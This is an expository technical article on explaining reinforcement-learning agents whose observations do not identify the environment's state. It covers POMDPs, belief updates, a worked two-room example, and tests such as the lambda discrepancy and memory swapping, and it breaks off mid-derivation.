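# Explaining AI agents when their observations do not identify the state of the environment

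## States, observations, histories and beliefs

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent is a program that acts in an environment over many steps. At each step it receives some information, picks an action and collects a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent may steer a robot through an office building, play a video game or control a process in a factory. Designers rarely write rules for its behaviour. Instead, a learning algorithm adjusts a neural network to increase the rewards, so nobody has stated the agent's reasons for acting. Researchers have therefore built many methods for explaining agents. Some highlight the parts of the input that most affect an action, some condense the behaviour into a few rules, and others infer goals that would explain it.

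Many of these methods assume that the agent's input at each step describes its situation completely. But a single picture from a robot's camera leaves out the robot's speed and whatever is behind it. Explaining such an agent requires distinguishing the situation itself, the agent's input at one moment, and what the agent could work out from all its inputs so far. The terms for these come from operations research and control theory, and AI researchers adopted them in the 1990s.

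### States, policies and value

The state of an environment is everything about it that affects what happens next, given the agent's actions. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with the simpler setting in which the agent always knows the state, called a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward.

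An MDP has the Markov property, meaning that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Also knowing the earlier states would not improve predictions. Whether the property holds depends partly on how the state is defined. If some past event does help to predict the future, the state description is missing information, and the solution is to add it.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions, and the value of a state under a policy π is the discounted reward that the agent expects from there on. Discounting means that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The value V then satisfies

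V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′: the reward now, plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent lands. For runs without a fixed end, Kaelbling and colleagues cite a result by Howard that some fixed mapping from states to actions is optimal from every starting state. An agent that sees the state therefore gains nothing from remembering how it got there. It can be a memoryless agent, one whose action depends only on its current observation.

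### Two rooms that look the same

We can check these ideas with numbers in a small example. An agent is in one of two rooms and has two actions, a and b.

| Where the agent is | Action a | Action b | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | leads to room 2 | changes nothing | "room" |
| Room 2 | leads back to room 1 | reaches the goal | "room" |
| Goal | (the run is over) | (the run is over) | "goal" |

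The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, multiplied by 0.9 for each step after the first, so the reward is 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. The example has two versions with the same rules for the rooms. In the fixed-start version, the agent always begins in room 1. In the random-start version, it begins in each room with probability 0.5.

An agent that could see which room it was in would press a in room 1 and b in room 2, for values of 0.9 and 1. This agent's observation, which is what it receives from the environment at one step, is "room" in both places. Treating two different states or histories as the same is called aliasing, and a memoryless agent cannot avoid it here. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that even perfect knowledge of the optimal policy does not help such an agent, because it cannot tell which state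 it is in and so which action applies. If it always presses a, it moves back and forth between the rooms forever, and if it always presses b, it never leaves room 1 when it starts there.

The agent's history, the sequence of its observations and actions so far, contains the information missing from its current observation. Suppose the agent has just pressed b and still observes "room". It must be in room 1, so pressing b again cannot reach the goal, but pressing a and then b is certain to. The observation before the final b is "room" in both cases, yet the probability that b reaches the goal is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, describe the general problem, which is that the current observation and action are no longer enough to predict the next observation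 and reward, so the observations lack the Markov property even though the states have it.

### Four cases

An environment is fully observable if each single observation identifies the state, and partially observable if at least two states can give the same observation. Textbooks often assume full observability for convenience. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), for example, does so openly when it treats the agent's input as the full state. Explaining an agent requires a finer division into four cases, because some kinds of partial observability do little harm to an explanation and others ruin it.

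#### The observation identifies the state

If room 1 is painted red and room 2 blue, the two-room example becomes an ordinary MDP. Full observability holds as long as no observation can come from two different states. A camera may still produce thousands of different images of the same state because of changes in light or sensor noise.

#### The observation does not identify the state, but the hidden part makes no difference to the agent's choices

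Suppose the rooms are still painted, but the blue room comes in two variants that look alike. Action a leads back to the red room in one variant and does nothing in the other, so the variants are different states. But action b reaches the goal from both, so an agent that presses b whenever it sees blue does as well as one that knows which variant it is in.

The theory of state abstraction studies when several states may be treated as one, and it offers more than one standard. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a loose standard that Jong and Stone called policy irrelevance, under which, roughly, states may be merged if they have the same optimal action. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a much stricter one, model irrelevance, under which merged states must give the same observations and, for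 every action, lead to the same merged groups with the same probabilities. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes Li and colleagues' ranking of such standards, with this kind of exact match at the fine end and "same optimal action" at the coarse end.

The two blue rooms meet the loose standard but not the strict one. An explanation of why a well-trained agent presses b can ignore which variant the agent is in, but an explanation of what would have happened if it had pressed a cannot. The variants can also differ in value. If reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 from one variant and 0.5 from the other, b would still be the best action in both, but the observation would not be enough to determine the value of the agent's state.

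In practice, people look for this case by comparing scores. Tao and colleagues call an environment memory-improvable if agents with more state information outperform agents with less, other things being roughly equal. They interpret a small gap cautiously, because the hidden information may matter little, or the choice of network or training settings may have obscured its effect.

#### The history identifies the state, though no single observation does

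*Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that steers by a first-person camera. One image may determine the robot's position but not its velocity, which it needs to decide how hard to brake. A few recent images determine both. Practitioners use this in frame stacking, which gives the agent several recent observations at once. In Atari games, a common test bed, one frame shows only part of the state, and researchers usually treat four consecutive frames as the full state.

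Efroni and colleagues formalize the idea by calling an environment m-step decodable if the observations and actions of the m most recent steps always determine the state. With m = 1, there is no partial observability. With larger m, treating each stretch of m steps as a single "megastate" gives an ordinary MDP whose optimal policy is also optimal for the original problem. However, the paper proves that in some of these environments, the number of samples a learner needs grows as the number of actions raised to the power m.

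The fixed-start version of the two-room example belongs in this case. The agent begins in room 1, every a switches rooms, and a b that does not end the run leaves the agent in room 1, so the history always determines the room. But no fixed window of recent steps is long enough for every run. Suppose one agent has only ever pressed a, while another first pressed b without effect and has pressed a since. After the same number of steps they are in different rooms, but once the first step is outside the window, their recent records are identical. An agent that stacks a fixed number of frames therefore cannot always tell which room it is in, but an agent that remembers a single bit and flips it at every a can. An explainer who knows that the history identifies the state still has to ask how far back the relevant part of the history lies.

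#### Even the history leaves only a belief

At the first step of the random-start version, the agent has received no information that favours either room. It can have at most a belief, meaning the probability of each state given the history. This is a technical term, and using it does not settle whether a program holds convictions.

Tao and colleagues illustrate this case with the game Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a grid to sink ships that it cannot see. They compare three kinds of observation, from least to most informative. The first shows only whether the last shot hit. The second, which they call perfect memory, is a grid of every past hit and miss. The third also shows where the ships are. The perfect-memory grid has the Markov property because earlier observations add no information to it, but it does not identify the state because the positions of the unhit ships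 remain hidden. An observation can therefore be Markov without making the state fully observable.

The two versions of the two-room example have the same rooms, actions and observations, but they fall under different cases because their starting conditions differ. Inspecting the sensors alone is therefore not enough to tell which case applies. The case can also change during a run. In the random-start version, the agent is certainly in room 1 after a single failed b, and the history identifies the state from then on.

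### The POMDP and the belief update

The standard model for all four cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), in which S, A, T and R form an MDP. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The tuple often also includes a discount factor γ, and in many later papers the observation depends only on the state. Full observability is the special case in which O never assigns the same observation to two different states.

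With the model in hand, an agent can compute its belief one step at a time and need not go back over its whole history. Let β(s) be the probability it gives to state s. (Most papers use the letter b, which names an action here.) After action a and observation o, the new belief is

β′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) β(s) / Pr(o | a, β),

where the sum runs over all states s in which the agent may have been. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, splits the calculation into two steps. The prediction step is the sum: it moves the old probabilities along the transitions to where the action would have taken the agent. The update step multiplies each result by the probability of the actual observation in that state. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

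Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, and the other three look alike. Moves east or west succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each ordinary square. It moves east and does not see the goal. Most of the probability on square 2 would have moved to the goal, and the observation rules that out. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total gives 0.1 on square 1 and 0.45 each on squares 2 and 4. After a second move east without seeing the goal, the beliefs are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is on square 4, based only on having moved east twice without seeing the goal. Since any move can go the wrong way, it cannot rule out any of the three squares until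 it sees the goal.

The random-start version of the two-room example follows the same pattern with cleaner numbers. The belief starts at 0.5 on each room.

If the agent presses a, the probabilities of room 1 and room 2 swap. The observation is "room" in either case, so it carries no information, and the new belief is again 0.5 and 0.5.

If the agent presses b instead, the 0.5 probability on room 2 moves to the goal and the 0.5 on room 1 stays there. Observing "room" then rules out the goal, so the agent must be in room 1. The updated probability of room 1 is its 0.5 divided by the 0.5 overall probability of observing "room", which is 1.

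### Why the belief can replace the history

A belief is much smaller than a history, which grows with every step, but an agent can choose actions equally well from either. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, credit Dynkin with the proof that the probabilities of the states are a sufficient statistic for the complete past, meaning that they contain all the information from the past that is relevant to choosing actions. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied a similar model, with finitely many states and actions and a finite number of steps.

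If two different histories leave the agent with the same belief and it follows the same plan after each, the expected reward of its next action is the same for both, because it is the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by the belief. The probability of each next observation also depends on the past only through the belief. By the update formula, the next belief is then the same for both histories after the same action and observation, so the argument repeats for as long as the plan lasts. Knowing which of the two histories occurred therefore cannot help the agent choose. In the random-start version, an agent that has just begun, one that has pressed a once and one that has pressed a ten times all hold the belief 0.5 and 0.5, so the same action is best for all of them.

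Kaelbling and colleagues conclude that a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. They note that, oddly, the agent then appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They explain that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the environment, so the probabilities are correct and the expected reward is the true expected reward.

The proviso that the model is correct is important. Consider an agent that assumes the fixed start but is placed in the random-start version. It is certain that it is in room 1, presses a, becomes certain that it is in room 2, and presses b. Half of the time it actually began in room 2, so a took it to room 1 and b fails. Its model gave that outcome a probability of zero, so the update formula requires dividing by zero. Zhu also warns that if an agent does not know the rules of its environment, its history stays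 useful even when it sees the whole physical state, because past transitions are evidence about the rules. Under the definition of state used here, unknown rules belong to the hidden part of the state because they affect what happens next.

Sufficiency also concerns only what is needed to choose the best action, and a particular agent may work quite differently. Exact beliefs take too much computation in most practical environments, so agents built on neural networks learn to compress the history into a vector of numbers, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The agent carries this vector, its memory state, from one step to the next. Tao and colleagues write the update as m′ = μ(o, a, m), where the function μ takes the latest observation and action and the previous memory state and returns the new one. The belief update likewise uses the latest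 observation and action and the previous belief, but no further similarity is guaranteed. Training shapes the memory state to lead to good actions, so it may merge histories that leave different beliefs or separate histories that leave the same one.

### An action that is both an attempt and a test

What should the agent do first in the random-start version? If it presses b, it reaches the goal at once with probability 0.5, for a reward of 1. Otherwise it knows that it is in room 1, presses a and then b, and reaches the goal on the third step, for 0.81. The value of b is

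0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.905.

If the agent presses a first, its belief does not change and it faces the same choice one step later. Its best choice is then b, so the value of a is 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.8145.

So b is better. It may reach the goal, and if it does not, it reveals the room. Kaelbling and colleagues emphasise that a POMDP has no separate class of actions for gathering information, because in general every action both changes the world and informs the agent. We can check how much this dual role is worth by adding a third action that takes one step and only reveals the room. An agent that knew its room from the start would have an expected return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. Looking first delays that return by one step, reducing it to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is better than a but worse than trying b immediately.

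Other starting odds show why the agent needs the whole belief, not just the most probable state. Let p be the probability that it starts in room 2. Starting with b is worth p + 0.81(1 − p), by the same reasoning as before. Starting with a is worth 0.9(1 − p) + 0.729p, because an agent that started in room 2 now needs four steps. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.25, and above that b is the better first action. At p = 0.3, b is worth 0.867 and a about 0.849, so the agent should press b even though it is probably in room 1, where b does nothing. It would be wrong to explain this choice by saying that the agent believes it is in room 2, because it considers room 1 more likely.

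## Checking whether a method assumes full observability, and whether it holds

Someone who treated the observation "room" as the state in the two-room example would have only one room to describe, so they could not say that the agent is unsure where it is or explain why it presses b as a test. Many methods for explaining agents rely on the same assumption, which is usually left unstated. Before relying on an explanation, it helps to check whether the method treats the observation as the state, and whether doing so causes problems in the environment at hand.

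### Where the assumption enters

Most of these methods come from explainable reinforcement learning, and surveys of the field show how common it is to assume full observability. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. It starts from an MDP, in which a policy maps each state to an action, written π(s) = a, and mentions POMDPs briefly in the background section as an extension of the standard model. It classifies methods by what they explain (a whole policy, one sequence of steps, or one choice of action from a state) and how they explain it, but not by what the agent can observe.

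Earlier surveys also treat full observability as the standard case. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the agent observes the current state at each step. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) define a policy as a mapping from states to actions and mention partially observable processes in a footnote, among several other departures from the standard model. Puiutta and Veith (2020) acknowledge in a footnote to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that an MDP assumes the agent sees the complete state of the world, which is "naturally, not always true", and then leave POMDPs aside for simplicity. Their table sorts fifteen methods by whether they explain the whole policy or a single decision, and by whether the explanation is built into the agent or produced after training. It does not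 show which methods would still work if part of the state were hidden.

These classifications ignore observability, so they don't show how many works treat POMDPs. One that does is *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024), which lets a user propose an alternative to what the agent did in a search-and-rescue task. The explanation then compares the average amounts of chosen features that the two policies would lead to.

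Methods defined on states are often applied to observations by changing the notation. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, all the algorithms it covers can run in partially observable settings if one writes the observation o for the state s, though performance may suffer. This is acceptable for a learning algorithm, because the worst result is a weaker agent. After the same substitution, an explanation still looks right, but it is no longer about the environment's states.

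*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) describes the MDP that results from treating observations as states, which it calls the effective MDP. The rewards and transition probabilities of this MDP are averages over the hidden states that can produce each observation, weighted by how often the agent is in each state.

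In the fixed-start version of the two-room example, an agent that presses a or b with equal probability visits room 1 four times and room 2 twice per run, on average. A third of its "room" observations therefore come from room 2, so in the effective MDP pressing b in "room" reaches the goal with probability 1/3. The actual probability is 0 from room 1 and 1 from room 2. The 1/3 also partly reflects how the agent behaves, not just what b does in this environment. It would be about 0.47 if the agent pressed a nine times in ten, and about 0.09 if it pressed a once in ten.

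Some explanation methods do this kind of averaging on purpose. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains a surprising policy by changing a model of the environment until an agent trained in the changed model behaves as the observer expected. In one example, a taxi drives to a fuel station before going to its passenger. It still makes this detour if it can drive through walls, but not if it can drive without fuel, so the explanation is that it needs fuel. Another kind of change merges states, for instance by ignoring the fuel level, and averages their rewards and transitions with weights that add up to 1. The averages in the effective MDP have the same form, but when someone writes o for s, the sensors determine which states are merged and the agent's behaviour determines the weights, whereas in a model transform the explainer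 chooses both.

The substitution enters at a different point in each family of methods.

| Family of methods | What it takes as input | Where the observation stands in for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler copies of the policy, such as decision trees, rules or programs | Recorded pairs of state and action | Each pair holds an observation, without what came before it |
| Policy graphs and other summaries of behaviour | Recorded sequences of states and actions | Steps with the same observation count as the same situation |
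| Saliency maps | The agent's network and its current input | The map covers the current input only, although memory may also affect the action |
| Counterfactual explanations | A state, and a changed version of it in which the agent would act differently | The change applies to the observation and leaves open what the hidden part and the history would be |
| Explanations from values, such as splitting the expected reward into parts | Q(s, a), the expected discounted reward of action a in state s | Q(o, a) is an average over the states behind o |
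| Explanations from predicted consequences | A transition function T(s, a, s′) | The learned transitions lead from observation to observation |
| Model transforms | An MDP that the explainer can modify | The list of states is a list of observations |
| Recovery of a world model | The agent's choices in each state | The choices go with observations, so one entry may cover several states |
| Inference of goals | Demonstrations made up of states and actions | The record may hold the full state when the agent received only an observation |

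The first row covers a large part of the field. Decision trees are the most common form among the interpretable policies that Saulières counts. Ten works train the agent as a tree from the start, and seventeen train a tree to imitate another agent.

The last row describes the opposite case from the others. An explainer with access to a simulator may record information that the agent never received, and then treat the agent as if it had that information.

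### Why it goes unnoticed

A typical paper uses s for the state of the environment in its formulas and for whatever the network receives in its experiments, so readers have no reason to check whether the two are the same.

The usual test environments also hide a method's reliance on full observability. Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, point out that researchers often formulate methods for POMDPs but test them on tasks where the state can be inferred from the images with little ambiguity. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), full observability is rare in many settings, and a robot's sensors may miss relevant factors at any one time step. So a method can pass all its published tests and first encounter a hidden state when it is deployed.

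A paper's label is not enough to establish whether a benchmark is fully observable, because researchers classify similar tasks differently. Islam and Huber describe their four simulated control tasks, in which the agent works from images, as near-fully observable, except for the one with a pole on a cart, where the pole can swing out of the camera's view. Tao and colleagues include similar image-based control tasks in a benchmark for partial observability, because a single image does not show the speed of each joint and some body parts block the view of others.

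In work on Atari games, the convention of treating four stacked frames as the full state hides the assumption of full observability. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes stacking recent observations as an approximation of what the agent needs for its decisions. Calling the stack the "state" makes this approximation easy to forget, and an explanation in terms of that state cannot refer to anything that happened five frames ago.

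Leaving partial observability out can also be reasonable, because it is hard to handle. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of theory on how much experience a learner needs, covers it in one section, described as deliberately brief. Planning in a general POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody expects a fast general method. Without further assumptions, the experience needed for learning grows with the space of possible beliefs, which is exponentially large. Yet the survey gives ordinary examples of hidden states, such as the disease when a medical system receives only lab results and symptoms, or the user's intent when a dialogue agent receives only the user's words.

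### Counting the states behind each observation

The most direct test of full observability needs a simulator that gives access to its full state. The explainer runs the agent many times, records the state and the observation at every step, and lists the states that occur with each observation. In the two-room example, the observation "room" occurs with two different states, so the environment is not fully observable.

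However, the length of a list is a poor guide to the damage. Allen and colleagues use a T-maze in which the colour of the first square tells the agent whether the reward will be up or down at a junction, which it reaches through a corridor. In one version, ten corridor states share one observation and two junction states share another. The corridor has the longer list, but the agent should keep going in all ten states, while the two junction states require opposite actions. So the explainer also has to check whether the states on each list share a best action or, for questions about other actions, whether they meet the stricter standard of model irrelevance.

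The count can miss hidden states because it covers only the states that the runs reach. For example, an agent that always presses b in the fixed-start version never leaves room 1, so its list for "room" has a single entry. The count can also miss hidden states when the observations are camera images, because sensor noise can make every image unique. Every list then has one entry, even if the images reveal almost nothing. The explainer has to group images that are the same for practical purposes, and the result depends on the grouping.

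Finally, the simulator's variables may leave out part of the state. Tao and colleagues list unknown opponents as a form of partial observability. In a board game, an agent can see the whole board, but the opponent's policy, which affects what happens next, is stored in a separate program from the simulator.

### Predicting the next step with and without the history

Without a simulator, the explainer can use recorded runs to partly check whether each observation identifies the state. If it does, earlier steps cannot improve predictions of the next observation and reward. The explainer can therefore train one model to predict these from the current observation and action, train another that also receives earlier steps, and compare the two on new runs.

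For the randomly acting agent in the fixed-start version, a model without the history can at best give the goal a probability of 1/3 after every b. A model with the whole history can work out which room the agent is in and predict every outcome correctly.

The agent that produced the runs affects the result here too. If it always pressed b from room 1, the next observation would always be "room", and the model without the history would be perfect. The length of the history also matters, since a fixed window of recent steps does not always reveal the room. But the computation and memory needed to compare full-history models grow exponentially with the length of the history, as Allen and colleagues point out.

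A gain in prediction may also be irrelevant to the agent's choices. If a lamp in both rooms lit up on every third step, the history would help to predict the lamp, but the lamp would not matter to the choice between a and b.

Even if the history brings no improvement, the observations may not identify the state. The perfect-memory grid in Battleship would pass this test, but an explainer would be wrong to conclude that the agent knows where the unhit ships are.

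### Comparing two estimates of value

Allen and colleagues' test avoids the need for full-history models by comparing two standard ways of estimating the same value, both of which require only observations, actions and rewards.

Monte Carlo estimation averages the total discounted reward that followed each visit to an observation. Temporal-difference learning (TD) instead adds the immediate reward to the discounted estimate for the next observation. This is valid only if the next observation contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future, so, unlike Monte Carlo estimation, TD assumes the Markov property. A parameter λ mixes the two methods, from pure one-step TD at λ = 0 to Monte Carlo at λ = 1. The lambda discrepancy is the size of the difference between the estimates for two values of λ. Its formal definition compares estimates for observation-action pairs, but comparing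 estimates for observations illustrates the idea.

Consider the randomly acting agent in the fixed-start version again. Its true value is about 0.647 in room 1 and 0.791 in room 2. Two visits in three are to room 1, so the Monte Carlo estimate for "room" is

2/3 × 0.647 + 1/3 × 0.791 ≈ 0.695.

For the TD estimate, the agent presses b half of the time, and b works one time in three, so each step reaches the goal with probability 1/6. The estimate V must then satisfy

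V = 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.9 × V,

which gives V ≈ 0.667. The two estimates differ, so "room" cannot be the state. (These figures count every visit equally. Allen and colleagues give later visits less weight, using the discount factor, which changes the pair to about 0.647 for TD and 0.692 for Monte Carlo.)

The TD estimate is the correct value for an imaginary environment in which the agent starts every step in a randomly drawn room, with probability 1/3 for room 2. In the real environment, the agent is in room 1 most of the time, and pressing a there takes it to room 2, one press from the goal. The Monte Carlo estimate for pressing a includes this benefit and is 0.669, while the TD estimate is 0.6. For b, the Monte Carlo estimate is 0.722 and the TD estimate is 0.733. An explanation based on TD values would therefore exaggerate the advantage of b over a.

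Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero whenever each observation comes from only one state, and that if it is nonzero for one memoryless policy, it is nonzero for almost every other. One exception is an agent that always presses a, or always presses b, in the fixed-start version. It never reaches the goal, so both estimates are 0. Such exceptions can matter in practice because trained agents often act without randomness, so the explainer should also run the test with a little randomness added to the agent's actions.

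For some environments, the discrepancy is zero under every policy even though the agent needs memory. One example is Parity Check, in which the agent sees one colour, then another, and then a white junction where it must go up or down. Going up is right only if the two colours belong to the same family, such as red followed by pink. All combinations are equally likely, and the average return after each single observation is zero, so the two estimates agree. Giving the agent one bit of memory with random rules for updating it almost always makes the discrepancy nonzero. The paper's analysis suggests that such environments are rare.

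The size of the discrepancy is harder to interpret than its presence. When Allen and colleagues gradually blended ambiguous observations into a fully observable T-maze, the discrepancy rose steadily from zero. But a larger discrepancy in one environment than in another does not mean that more is hidden there. In the random-start version of the two-room example, the TD estimate is 0.714 and the Monte Carlo estimate is 0.705. This gap is smaller than in the fixed-start version, even though the agent knows less.

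The proofs apply to estimates that have finished converging, but two neural networks in the middle of training can disagree simply because one of them is still inaccurate. Still, the measure seems to provide a useful signal at scale. Allen and colleagues trained agents with memory to reduce the discrepancy alongside their usual objective, and these agents did better than ordinary agents with memory on Battleship, a partially observable version of PacMan, and two sizes of RockSample, in which a robot must test rocks with an unreliable sensor. This support is indirect, since it shows that the measure helps training, not that it diagnoses any particular environment correctly.

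### Training with and without memory

The next test, which many researchers use informally, is to train one agent with memory and one without and see whether memory helps. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, gave an early version for deep networks by adding recurrence to Deep Q-Learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. They reported that memory narrowed the gap between the values estimated from observations and those of the underlying states.

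In the fixed-start version of the two-room example, an agent with memory can earn 0.9, while no memoryless agent averages more than about 0.65.

Results are harder to interpret in larger environments. Tao and colleagues trained agents on simulated walking robots with some of the sensor readings removed. They expected agents with the full readings to do best, but agents with recurrent networks and incomplete readings beat memoryless agents with complete ones more often than not. In these tasks, something other than missing information, perhaps the type of network, was limiting the memoryless agents. An agent with memory can therefore outperform a memoryless one even when the observations are complete. Other settings also affect scores. In one of the robot tasks, wider networks gave consistent but shrinking gains. In a maze task, changing the number of environment copies run in parallel changed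 the results, although the total amount of experience was the same.

Their remedy is the comparison that defines a memory-improvable environment. With the settings fixed, the agent with more state information provides a performance ceiling, and the agent with only the current observation provides a floor. If the agent with memory performs between the two, its gain probably comes from making up for hidden information. They found this pattern for three memory-based algorithms in every environment of their benchmark, with thirty training runs per result.

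The ceiling requires information that the agent normally lacks, but there are workarounds. For Battleship, the ceiling was the average score of a program that plays optimally given its beliefs. For Crafter, a survival game that is already partially observable, the player's inventory was hidden, and the ceiling was an agent that could see it.

Finding no gain from memory is just as hard to interpret, because a memory agent that never learned to remember would do no better than a memoryless one, whatever the environment hides. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning vs Deep Q-Learning on a simple Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Minecraft* (2019) describes recurrent agents as trickier and slower to train than standard ones, and asks whether they are worth using even when the task is partially observable. Tao and colleagues recommend the T-maze as a sanity check, because its best possible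 score is known for every corridor length. If the agent cannot learn to remember a single colour there, its failure elsewhere is weak evidence about the environment.

The test also takes substantial resources, and it uses new agents instead of the one being explained. It can show that an environment rewards memory, but the original agent may have learned something quite different.

### Changing the memory of a trained agent

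To find out whether that agent uses its history, the explainer can replace its memory state at some step of a run while keeping the observation the same. The replacement can be the memory state the agent has at the start of a run, or one recorded in a different run when the observation was the same. If the action changes, the current observation alone cannot explain it. This test requires access to the inside of the agent, but no further training.

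An agent might learn the fixed-start version by keeping one bit, which flips whenever it presses a. After the first a, the observation is "room", the bit stands for room 2, and the agent is about to press b. If the explainer resets the bit, the agent presses a instead, which returns it to room 1 and flips the bit to stand for room 2. It then presses b forever without effect, because a failed b does not flip the bit. An agent that tracked its belief in the random-start version would infer from the first failed b that it was in room 1, and would recover. Changing an agent's memory can therefore reveal something about what the memory contains as well as whether it matters.

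Agents without a single memory state need a variation of this check. A transformer is a kind of network that reads its history from a fixed window of inputs, so the explainer replaces the earlier inputs in that window. For an agent with stacked frames, the explainer replaces the older frames.

If an action stays the same after one swap, that is only weak evidence that the agent ignores its memory, because the two memory states may lead to the same action at that point and different ones later. The explainer should try many swaps and compare whole runs. Resetting the memory can also change the action for reasons that don't apply to the agent's usual behaviour. This can happen if the starting memory never occurs with the current observation in normal operation, because the network then receives a combination outside its training. Swapping in memory states that occurred with the same observation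 reduces this risk.

Even a careful memory-swapping test shows only whether the agent uses its history, not whether the environment requires it. A memoryless agent has nothing to swap, so it will look unaffected by its history even where that history is vital. An agent may also rely on its memory when the current observation would have been enough. The result therefore needs to be read alongside one of the tests of the environment. If the observation hides something that matters and the agent ignores its history, its actions may need to be explained by a limitation, namely that it cannot tell two situations apart and so does the same thing in both.

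### Partial observability that comes from generalising

So far it has been obvious which environment to test, but this is no longer obvious when an agent trains in one set of environments and then acts in others, as most agents outside research do.

Suppose a company has many buildings, each with two rooms that work like those in the two-room example. The two rooms in a building always have different colours, so the colour identifies the room and each building is an ordinary MDP. An agent trains in buildings with a red room and a blue room, where red is always room 1. It then starts work in the green room of a building whose other room is yellow. Nothing in its training shows which of the two is room 1, so let each possibility have probability 0.5.

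The agent's problem is now the same as in the random-start version, so it should press b first, for an expected reward of 0.905. The best fixed rules mapping colours to actions average only 0.5. One of these is to always press b, which succeeds on the first press or never.

Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, explains that trying to generalise creates implicit partial observability, even when the problem is a fully observed MDP. The paper behind that post, also called *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), contrasts this with supervised learning, where a model can generalise well without explicitly representing what its training left uncertain. An image classifier gives one answer per picture, whereas an agent has to act again after a failure and can learn something about where it is from that failure. The resulting problem is called an epistemic POMDP because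 the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge and not from the environment's own randomness.

Some fixed rule from colours to actions is optimal in the green and yellow building, and someone who knew the building could write it down. But the agent has no way to know which rule it is, so the building is not fully observable to the agent. The meaning of the colours is part of the hidden state, as unknown rules of an environment always are.

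To run these tests, the explainer has to pool all the buildings that the agent's training leaves possible. Testing only the new building would miss the ambiguity, because a count would find one state behind "green", the history would not improve predictions, and the two estimates of value would agree. Across the pooled buildings, "green" covers two states, one in which it means room 1 and one in which it means room 2.

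It takes judgement to decide how many possibilities the training leaves open. If the paler room had been room 1 in every training building, an agent that had learned this pattern could immediately tell the rooms apart in the new building. So the same building can be fully observable for one agent and partially observable for another, depending on their training.

Hidden rules can involve things less visible than colour. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) distinguishes hidden states from hidden dynamics, where quantities that govern how the environment responds change without the agent being told. Its review of earlier work notes that agents with memory can in principle handle both. Tao and colleagues give examples of mazes whose start and goal change between runs, and video games that generate a new level for each run.

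An agent can also see more in use than it did in training. Islam and Huber randomly mask parts of the images while their system learns to predict its environment, and remove the masks for evaluation. Masking improved results on three of their four control tasks but made almost no difference on the fourth, the pole on a cart, which they think is probably because that task is already partially observable. Judging what such a system can see from its training conditions would underestimate it, so the checks have to match the conditions in which the agent operates.

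In the green and yellow building, a well-trained agent with memory might press b in the green room, find itself still in the green room, and then press a. This looks inconsistent to an explainer who treats the colour as the state, because the agent took two different actions in the same state. But the agent's information about what green means changed between the two actions.

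## Explaining an agent that acts on its current observation alone

The agent in the green room could recover because it remembered its failed press. A memoryless agent cannot recover this way. Designers often build memoryless agents on purpose, because an agent doesn't need memory if its observation identifies the state. When the observation doesn't identify the state, the agent's best policy may choose some actions at random, and the values it learns combine different situations, so both the policy and the values are easy to misread.

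### Why the best memoryless policy may be random

In the fixed-start version of the two-room example, a memoryless agent has only two deterministic policies: always pressing a or always pressing b. Neither reaches the goal, so both earn 0.

Choosing at random does better. Let p be the probability that the agent presses a, and let V₁ and V₂ be the values of the two rooms. Since b does nothing in room 1 and ends the run in room 2,

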